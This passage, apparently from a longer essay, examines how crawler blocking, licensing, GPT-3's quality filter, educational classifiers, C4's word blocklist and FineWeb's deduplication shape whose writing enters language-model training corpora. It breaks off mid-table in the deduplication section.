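Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's readership. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared publishers that blocked the crawlers with publishers that had not yet blocked them or never did. About 75% of the top publishers blocked them, and their weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. Records of human browsing show a similar but less certain drop, so the lost visits were probably not all from bots. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. The estimate covers the period before Google introduced AI Overviews and may not hold now, but it suggests that sites that depend heavily on being found have a reason to keep allowing crawlers.

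Licensing agreements bring blocked publishers' text back into the corpus, but only for the developer that signs them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while barring others, which they attribute to such agreements. Two companies that crawl the web in the same month may therefore collect different newspapers. Developers are also more likely to negotiate with a national paper than with thousands of small sites, so licensing tends to restore the largest publishers first.

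The law could change who is in the corpus more than robots.txt does. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles without permission. If courts allow such training, developers can use text even if its owner has opted out, which reduces the skew from opt-outs. If courts require permission, the corpus will depend more on which owners sell their text and which never object. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that British news organisations also support a legal ban on crawlers that disguise their identity, following a similar proposal in New York State.

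Publishers have a strong case for being allowed to block AI crawlers. They paid for the reporting, and a chatbot that answers from it may take their readers. It would be strange to require a newspaper to supply a competitor for free because conspiracy sites do. Blocking skews the corpus, which is a real problem, but developers are better placed to deal with it. They can buy licences, remove sites known for fabrication, or adjust how they sample the remaining text, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest.

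In the worked example, counting each remaining reputable document 2.3 times would restore the original ratio. This works well only if the outlets that stayed resemble those that left. The experiment without news publishers suggests that they may be similar enough for widely repeated facts, but reweighting cannot recover an investigation that only one newspaper carried out if that newspaper has left.

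Each of these remedies also requires somebody to decide which outlets are reputable and how much of their text a corpus should contain. A developer that has seen these figures and leaves the mix as it is has also made a choice. In 2023, defenders of the modest neutrality claim could fairly say that nobody chose the skew, since no publisher blocked GPTBot to increase the share of misinformation.

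## GPT-3's quality filter: whose writing counts as good

After collecting all the pages that site owners allow, developers usually discard most of them. Few people would object to removing spam and lists of keywords, but developers mostly use a quality filter to decide what else counts as poor writing. One might hope that the filter would also remove the misinformation sites that remain when newspapers block AI crawlers.

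The best-studied quality filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. OpenAI described it in enough detail for other researchers to rebuild it and test whose writing it keeps.

### How the filter worked

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, explain the method in an appendix. They had 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019, and reduced it to 570 gigabytes in these steps:

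1. They collected reference text to serve as examples of good writing. It included Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to.
2. They took unfiltered Common Crawl pages, whatever their quality, as the contrasting examples.
3. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the words on the page.
4. The classifier gave every crawled page a score between 0 and 1. The more a page resembled the reference text, the higher its score.
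5. A random draw then decided whether the page stayed, with better odds for higher scores.
6. Finally, they removed near-identical documents.

For the draw, they took a random number $X$ from a Pareto distribution with the parameter $\alpha = 9$, and kept a page with score $s$ if $X$ was greater than $1-s$. In NumPy, the software they used, such a number can be anything above 0, and it exceeds $x$ with probability $(1+x)^{-9}$. The chance of keeping the page is therefore

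$$P(X > 1-s) = (1 + 1 - s)^{-9} = (2-s)^{-9}$$

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

Brown and colleagues used a random draw instead of a fixed cut-off so that some pages unlike the reference text would get in. They set $\alpha$ to 9 to match the scores of WebText pages, which makes a page that scores 0.9 16 times as likely to stay as one that scores 0.5. For *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, researchers used the same kind of rule but set $\alpha$ to 3, because that gave them the amount of text they needed. This kept about 24% of their crawled pages, whereas GPT-3's setting would have kept 6%.

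Training also gave the reference text more weight. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over but on only 44% of the filtered crawl, so a Wikipedia article was used, on average, nearly eight times as often as a page that had passed the filter.

Gururangan and colleagues examined who wrote and selected this reference text. WebText came from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and The Guardian supplied the most. The Reddit users who upvoted these pages unknowingly helped define good writing for GPT-3.

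### High school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter favours by comparing the same kind of text from different places. They used 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019, and linked each school by ZIP code and county to official data on house prices, education and rural population. They then rebuilt OpenAI's classifier, using open substitutes for the reference text, and scored every article with it.

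Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 of the schools, a newspaper's average score rose by about 0.01 with any one of these differences when the other factors were held constant: 14 percentage points more urban residents in the county, 17 points more adults with degrees, houses worth twice as much, or four times as many students.

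The random draw turns these small differences in score into larger relative differences in the chance of entering the corpus. According to the same regression, a newspaper in an entirely urban county would score about 0.07 higher than one in an entirely rural county. An article with a score of 0.37 has a 1.2% chance of entering the corpus, compared with 0.8% for one with a score of 0.30, so a gap of that size makes the urban article almost one and a half times as likely to get in.

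Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. All the schools used the same website template, and the factors in the regression explain only 14% of the variation between newspapers. The regression also doesn't hold the subject of the articles constant. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, scores depended heavily on subject and style. Compared with articles about food, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher, and articles about sport scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 0.09, while writing in the first or second person lowered it by 0.05.

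The filter favours long, impersonal articles on subjects that newspapers cover, and students in some places may write more of those than students in others. It probably does not detect a school's wealth or location directly. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted less text from rural schools, so this study does not refute the modest version of the neutrality claim, that nobody chose the bias. But the bias is systematic, and it results from OpenAI's choice of which text to use as the model of good writing.

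If the score measured quality in some ordinary sense, that might still be a fair result. Gururangan and colleagues compared it with three other standards:

- **Accuracy of news.** They scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference.
- **Exam marks.** Among 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the score had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered much more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored far higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
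- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

The researchers point out that each of these standards has its own biases. For example, white authors have won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes. But a filter that measured quality should agree clearly with at least one of the standards. The first comparison also suggests that such a filter can't be relied on to remove misinformation, because unreliable sites can publish text in the style of a newspaper.

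### Occupations and regions

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, so the pattern may not extend to the rest of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl that have a page where the owners describe themselves. They used software to extract the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters from earlier language models, six that judge quality and four that identify English.

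For most of the filters, the researchers considered a lenient setting, which removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and a strict one, which keeps the highest-scoring 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, the lenient setting would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages, and the strict setting would keep about 10%. The table shows the occupations with the highest removal and retention rates for four classifiers that differ only in their reference text.

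| Reference text | Most often kept at the strict setting | Most often removed at the lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

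The results closely reflect the reference text. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on prize-winners and musicians. The Wikipedia classifier also removed about 20% of pages by people who describe themselves as "momma" or "mama".

Lucy and colleagues found that the pages of people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower in all five of the quality filters that use a trained model. The tendency was small but statistically significant. The pattern is broader than advertising, although many of these pages, such as home inspectors' websites, are probably mostly advertising that a language model loses little without.

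The filters did not favour the rich and powerful on every measure. Nearly all of them favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editors. The researchers also found no significant relation between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

Some developers have tried to avoid the problem by using simple rules instead of a classifier. For its model Gopher, DeepMind wanted to remove poor text "while minimising potential for bias", according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It discarded pages with fewer than 50 words, for example, and pages whose average word was unusually short or long. Lucy and colleagues found that Gopher's rules removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers' pages. A minimum length applies to every page regardless of subject, but people who present their work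 mainly in photographs end up with much less text in the corpus.

Of the four programs that identify English, CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page connected with Eastern Asia as one connected with Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites in the sample sell equipment, and product lists tend to score badly, but pages from Asia had the lowest scores in all four programs even when the researchers held subject constant. The programs sometimes failed to recognise English that contained foreign names, and some of the pages had paragraphs in two languages. An English corpus may therefore leave out the English text of a Chinese company that publishes its site in both languages.

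Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers combine several and set their own cut-offs. The study's percentages therefore show what each filter tends to do, not what any particular corpus contains.

### From good writing to educational writing

Since 2024 many developers have judged pages by their educational value, a more explicit standard than similarity to Wikipedia and newspapers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how one team used this standard to build FineWeb-Edu. The team asked Llama 3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching. A page earned its third point if it was suitable for educational use and introduced concepts from school curricula. To keep Llama from favouring very technical pages, the team told it to look for material at primary and middle school level. The team then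 trained a much smaller model to imitate Llama's scores, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

The change affected how well the resulting models predicted different kinds of text. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The FineWeb team found that perplexity on scientific papers fell from 32 for models trained on FineWeb to 23 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. It also fell on Wikipedia's mathematics articles, but it rose from 24 to 30 on Reddit and from 11 to 15 on Wikipedia's articles about sport and recreation. On a general sample of Common Crawl it rose from 14.5 to 18.3, which is a loss if a base model is considered neutral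 because it mirrors the web.

A second widely used filter selects for different text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually known as DCLM, trained a classifier to recognise two sources and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. The sources were OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training assistants, and the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the replies. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that this classifier may have learned to score news articles poorly because they do not look like answers to questions. A news report could therefore score well under GPT-3's filter and badly under DCLM's.

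Both newer filters weaken the case for treating the base model as a neutral baseline. Llama 3 70B Instruct had already gone through post-training when it graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, and DCLM's classifier favors pages that resemble text written to train assistants. A person who downloads a base model to avoid the habits of assistants may get one trained on data that an assistant helped select.

Educational scoring is now common beyond FineWeb-Edu. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the top half of pages by educational score in one late phase of training and the top 35% in the next. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic model whose developers graded Arabic pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt, in its original form and in translation, so the FineWeb-Edu team's idea of what belongs in a school helped select text in another language. This filter gave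 the best test results of those the developers compared.

### Audits of the newer filters

Researchers know more about the style and subjects that educational filters favour than about whose pages they remove. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while preserving their information. All three educational classifiers they tested scored the rewritten pages higher, and the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of the pages failed before rewriting but passed afterwards.

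Some of this may be reasonable, since a clearer page is more useful for teaching and the grading prompt mentions coherent writing. But two people who know the same thing can have different chances of getting their writing into the corpus because one of them writes like an encyclopedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to grade 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and these scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had chosen pages on which rewriting made a large difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

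The FineWeb team checked for bias by counting words rather than writers. It found, for instance, that "man" appears much more often than "woman" in FineWeb, and that in FineWeb-Edu "man" is associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy". Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited filters for harmful content, which are a separate step. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, came closer to showing who is missing. They found that 13 of 16 filters were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. None of these studies connects educational scores with writers' occupations or home regions, as Lucy and colleagues did for the older filters.

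### What the benchmarks reward

Developers can defend quality filters on the practical ground that models trained on filtered text do better on tests. FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. DCLM's classifier beat one trained on an imitation of GPT-3's reference text by 3.5 points, averaged over 22 tests. A more knowledgeable model benefits a reader in a rural county as much as anyone else.

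Testing also helps developers catch mistaken assumptions. The DCLM team found that models trained on pages from sites that many others link to did no better than models trained on a random selection, even though choosing such pages sounds sensible and resembles the way Common Crawl decides what to collect.

This defence fits GPT-3's own filter less well. Brown and colleagues set its strictness to match WebText, and the improvement they reported was a lower loss on other collections of text, not a higher test score. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) later compared models trained on equal amounts of text selected by the same kind of filter at different levels of strictness. Aggressive filtering made the models worse at a range of tasks.

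How well the newer filters do depends on which abilities are tested, as it did with Olmo 3's mixture of topics. FineWeb-Edu uses a prompt to select pages that suit a school curriculum, and it helps most on tests that resemble school and university exams. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares it directly with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and another science test, while DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which are about everyday situations. The SmolLM2 team mixed the two in a ratio of 60 to 40.

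Deas and colleagues make a similar point about dialect. Developers choose training data by how models score on tests drawn from sources such as academic exams and video captions. These sources contain very little African American Language, so removing it from the training data barely lowers the scores. Developers could likewise remove most of what quilters and small-town students write with little effect on a model's MMLU score.

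Developers who agree on the aim can also disagree about which pages are good. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of how well existing classifiers predict the team's own labels for pages to keep and pages to discard. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a page labelled "keep" above one labelled "discard", so guessing would score 0.5. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.517, DCLM's scored 0.648, and one the Beam team trained itself scored 0.913. The report warns that agreement with human judgement does not necessarily predict which data will train a model most efficiently.

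Developers might be able to keep most of the benefit of filtering with less of the skew. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that classifier filters help because they remove bad pages, not because the pages they keep resemble the reference text. If so, a developer could discard the obvious junk and be less selective about the rest. The DCLM results suggest otherwise, since keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0 on the main set of tests, against 38.7 for the top 20%. That 2.3-point gain may be worth having, but a developer should know whose writing the stricter filter removes. Lucy and colleagues have released their dataset of websites and self-descriptions, so anyone building a new filter can check which occupations and regions it removes before training a model on the result.

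## C4's word blocklist: dialects and groups removed by a safety rule

A blocklist removes a page for containing a single listed word, whereas GPT-3's quality filter scored each page as a whole. Google researchers used the best-studied blocklist in 2019 to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, for training their T5 model. Other developers later included C4 in their own corpora.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how the team cleaned the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl with simple rules. For example, they kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped any page that contained a curly bracket, which usually comes from computer code, or a word on a public list of obscene terms. Their stated reason for excluding pages with these words was practical,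 though researchers now discuss the exclusion as a safety rule. The team mentioned offensive language alongside source code and placeholder text as material unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarisation.

### A list made for a search box

The list came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company says it uses the words to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Its test for including a word is "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and it acknowledges that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures. A crude list is good enough for that purpose, because a customer can still type "sex" if the search box doesn't suggest it. C4's filter, however, removes the entire page when it finds a match.

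Long pages are especially likely to contain a match. Suppose a share $p$ of all words are on the list and they occur at random. A page of $n$ words then survives with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist, a 400-word page would pass the filter 96% of the time, a 4,000-word essay 67% of the time, and an 80,000-word novel almost never. Listed words cluster on certain pages, so long works pass more often than this, but the filter still removed longer pages disproportionately. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the blocklist removed 8% of C4's pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of its tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430.

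### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist to see what it had removed. They used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Most of what the blocklist removed was therefore not pornography, though some of the other 69% may still have been harmful, since a page about politics can be abusive.

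To classify pages by dialect, the researchers used a statistical model that other linguists had fitted to 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language (AAL), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth, mixed category. The researchers gave each page the most likely label.

| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
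|---|---|---|
| AAL | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

This is partly because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues cite research showing that people find the word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a word list matches it regardless of who is speaking.

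The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the group and being removed:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{mention})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

The value is above zero if pages that mention the group are removed more often than average. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", had the highest values. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages mentioning either word did contain the kind of content the rule was meant to remove, but the percentages are rough because the sample was small.

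Later studies found similar patterns for other groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested the same list on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people with a Wikipedia page. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Some of this gap reflects real sexual content. Across the word lists and toxicity classifiers they tested, the most common occupation among the Western women in removed sentences was pornographic actor. The list also removes some sentences by mistake, because its most frequent match, "dick", is also a man's name.

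Stranisci and colleagues looked only at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These figures suggest that the list affects text about transgender people more than text about others, though they are not removal rates for the web as a whole. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary flagged text is probably lower.

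### AAL that is missing and AAL that is distorted

Even without the blocklist, C4 would contain little AAL. Deas and colleagues applied the same tweet-based model to 12 open corpora and to C4 without its blocklist.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The blocklist removed over a third of C4's AAL documents, but these made up only about one in 900 documents before it was applied. Most of the shortage therefore comes from what people publish on the open web, what the crawler finds and what the other rules remove. AAL's share of FineWeb-Edu is about one-thirtieth of its share of FineWeb, so selecting for educational value reduced AAL's share far more than the blocklist did.

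Even these low figures probably include many texts that are not AAL. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts that the model had rated 50–60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23.0% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The model was trained on tweets, and on web pages it appears to classify the name Lil Wayne as dialect. It may also miss AAL in a long document written mostly in another variety.

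This also makes the 42% removal rate that Dodge and colleagues reported less certain, because some of those pages were probably not in AAL. But Deas and colleagues found supporting evidence with a second tool, which detects 17 grammatical constructions, including habitual "be", as in "He be driving", and the missing verb in "He at home". The blocklist made all 17 less frequent. It reduced the missing verb especially sharply, so it may affect some regions and social classes more than others.

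The AAL that remains often misrepresents the people who speak it. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of AAL were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person. The rest included companies' social media posts, such as one telling readers to "ball out by clicking the link below", and posts by forum users imitating the dialect. Such judgments can be wrong, and in an earlier study annotators judged 21% of genuine AAL texts to be unnatural or not written by a human. At least 12% of C4's AAL documents also overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

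The annotators rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures deserve little weight, because the annotators agreed no more often than chance on stereotypes and only slightly more often than chance on appropriateness. Both rates were higher without the blocklist, so the rule had some of its intended effect. Many of the inappropriate texts that passed the filter contained a listed word written with asterisks or an altered spelling.

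Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts classified as African American Language (AAL) and as White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, even though it contains little AAL. Dialect may not explain the whole difference, because the AAL texts were shorter on average and many may not have been AAL.

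In a second test, the researchers used AAL from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of real conversations over both tweets and hip hop lyrics. This is encouraging, but there are few such transcripts online for the filters to keep.

Missing text and distorted text need different remedies. A looser filter would let in more African American Language (AAL), but much of it would be lyrics and imitation. Adding ordinary speech requires collecting it from speakers, and Deas and colleagues warn that doing this without the speakers' consent could harm their privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not answer in AAL, although other users have reported problems when software fails to understand it. A base model cannot easily learn to understand AAL without also learning to produce it, because it learns to understand text by learning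 to predict it.

### Keeping abuse out and keeping it in

Dropping the blocklist restores medical pages and debates about marriage, but also a good deal of abuse. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data had a toxicity score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Removing only the abuse is hard, because people who describe being abused often repeat the words used against them. Students in the study by Stranisci and colleagues gave hate speech and discrimination as the reason to remove 14 sentences, and first-person testimony as the reason to keep 16.

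A word list also misses prejudice in polite language. Dodge and colleagues tested a version of T5 with questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to associate "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The text that passed the blocklist therefore still portrayed the two groups unevenly, though this does not prove that the corpus caused the model's bias.

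*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on how toxicity filtering affects a model. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 without its blocklist and on several filtered versions. One version used the Shutterstock list. Others used Perspective, a classifier trained on ratings of online comments, and removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. The researchers then trained each model further to recognise toxic text and tested how well it did. Separately, they measured how often the models produced toxic text when given prompts likely to draw it out. The last two columns show the change relative to the unfiltered version.

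| Filter | Text left | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Perspective, above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective, above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective, above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

Filtering made the models less abusive but somewhat worse at recognising abuse, which matters to a website that wants to use a model for moderation. The loss was small with moderate filters, but the strictest filter lowered the score on the hardest test, which contains examples designed to fool a classifier, from 84.2 to 75.6. Most filters also lowered scores on general question-answering, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting, though the filtered models had less text to learn from.

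Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 had nearly the same effects as using the Shutterstock list, while removing about a third less text. But the comparison favours Perspective, because the researchers also used it to measure the toxicity of the models' output. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic. The toxicity classifiers that Deas and colleagues tested also gave AAL worse scores, so replacing the word list with a classifier may not help AAL speakers much.

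Developers can also keep toxic text in the training data and manage its effects. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) proposes labeling each training passage with a toxicity score or a written instruction. The labels still come from a classifier, so they include any mistakes it makes about dialect. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports mixing text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into C4. Adding more 4chan text made the base model more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on more 4chan text, up to a certain proportion, ended up less toxic than those trained on less. The least toxic base model may therefore not be the best starting point for an inoffensive assistant.

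Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text, and the evidence supports them, since a single word is a poor guide to what a page contains. Filtering reduces the presence of AAL speakers and gay people in the corpus and makes models worse at recognising the abuse they receive. But if a developer removes nothing, the model learns more of that abuse, and the same people are often its targets.

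## FineWeb: how removing duplicates changes whose text counts

Developers use filters and blocklists to decide whether a page enters the corpus, and deduplication to decide how many times its text counts. Web text repeats for many reasons, such as news sites reprinting agency stories, companies pasting the same terms and conditions, and Common Crawl saving the same page again in later snapshots.

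A developer removing duplicates has to decide how similar two pages must be to count as the same text, and how many copies to keep. The FineWeb team, at the company Hugging Face, tried several approaches and published the results, including the failures, in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

### How FineWeb finds near-copies

Finding exact copies is easy, but reprinted stories often differ by a headline or a few words, and nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents. FineWeb's team used MinHash, a method that estimates the overlap between documents from short signatures:

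1. The software lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a document.
2. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives the document a signature of 112 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers.
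5. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.
6. The software joins matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each, chosen at random.

Let $s$ be the similarity of two documents, meaning the number of five-word sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. For any one hash function, each of these distinct sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents keep the same number only if that sequence is one they share, which has probability $s$. All 8 numbers in a bucket therefore agree with probability $s^8$, and all 14 buckets fail to match with probability $(1-s^8)^{14}$. The chance that the software treats the documents as duplicates is

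$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

At a similarity of 0.75, for example, $s^8$ is 0.10, so each bucket fails to match 90% of the time. All 14 fail 23% of the time, so the chance of a match is 77%. The last column below shows the same calculation for RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus deduplicated with 450 buckets of 20 numbers.

| Similarity | Chance of a match in FineWeb | Chance of a match in RefinedWeb |
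|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

RefinedWeb's cut-off is sharper, but it needs 9,000 hash functions. The FineWeb team accepted more uncertainty near the threshold to save computing and storage.

Small edits can keep the software from matching two nearly identical texts. Suppose a local paper prints a 100-word agency item, which has 96 five-word sequences, and changes one word in the middle. The two versions share 91 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.90, and the software almost certainly matches them. If the paper instead changes three widely spaced words, the similarity falls to 0.73 and the chance of a match to 69%. Clustering can still join the two versions if both match a third.

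### One snapshot at a time or all at once

After basic filtering, the team had 36 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots. It first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest and deleting any text it had already seen. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total.

The team expected full deduplication to help. It trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version of the data and averaged their scores over eight benchmarks. The model trained on the fully deduplicated text did only slightly better than one trained on the text with all its duplicates left in, and much worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

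To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from late 2013. It trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept. It also deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained another model on those. The model trained on the removed text did better. Team members read samples and found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages in the text they had kept than in the text they had removed.

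This happened because the team removed duplicates from the newest snapshot to the oldest. If a page stayed online for years, they kept its newest copy and deleted the one from 2013. The 2013 snapshot was left with mostly text that the crawler never found again. Each lasting page was still in the corpus, but only once. Suppose the crawler saves 100 lasting pages ten times each and 100 junk pages once each. Junk is 9% of the documents if the developer keeps every copy, and 50% if the developer keeps one copy of each page.

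The team then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. It also tried four lighter ways of removing the duplicates that remained between snapshots, but all four lowered the scores.

| Deduplication | Tokens left, in trillions | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | Well below RefinedWeb |
| Across all snapshots | 4 | Slightly better than none |
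| Within each snapshot | 20 | Level with RefinedWeb |
| …then one document per web address | 5.6 | Worse than within each snapshot |
| …then one copy of each line | 4.4 | Worse |
| …then one copy of each longer line, dropping documents left with under three sentences | 2.9 | Worse |
| …then one copy of each run of three lines | 3.7 | Worse |

The team hypothesizes that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. It also used the 2013 result to design new filters. It treated the version deduplicated on its own as good text and the fully deduplicated version as bad text, then looked for measurements that separated them. One resulting rule drops any page where 12% or less of the lines end in punctuation. Text that had lasted on the web therefore helped define good formatting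 for every other page.

The FineWeb team points out a weakness in these experiments. If a corpus of 20 trillion tokens consisted of 100 identical snapshots, a random sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document fewer than two times on average, but training on the whole corpus would use each one 100 times. Tests on samples can therefore miss much of the harm that repetition does to a large model.

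### Copies as votes

Suppose a news agency story appears on 500 websites and a blog post of the same length appears on one. If the crawler saves each page once, keeping every copy gives the story 500 times the weight of the post, and keeping one copy of each text gives them equal weight. Under FineWeb's rule, their relative weight depends on how often the crawler returns to each page. Suppose the crawler takes ten snapshots and saves all 500 copies of the story in every one, but the blog post in only two.

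| Rule | Copies of the story | Copies of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every copy | 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 to 1 |
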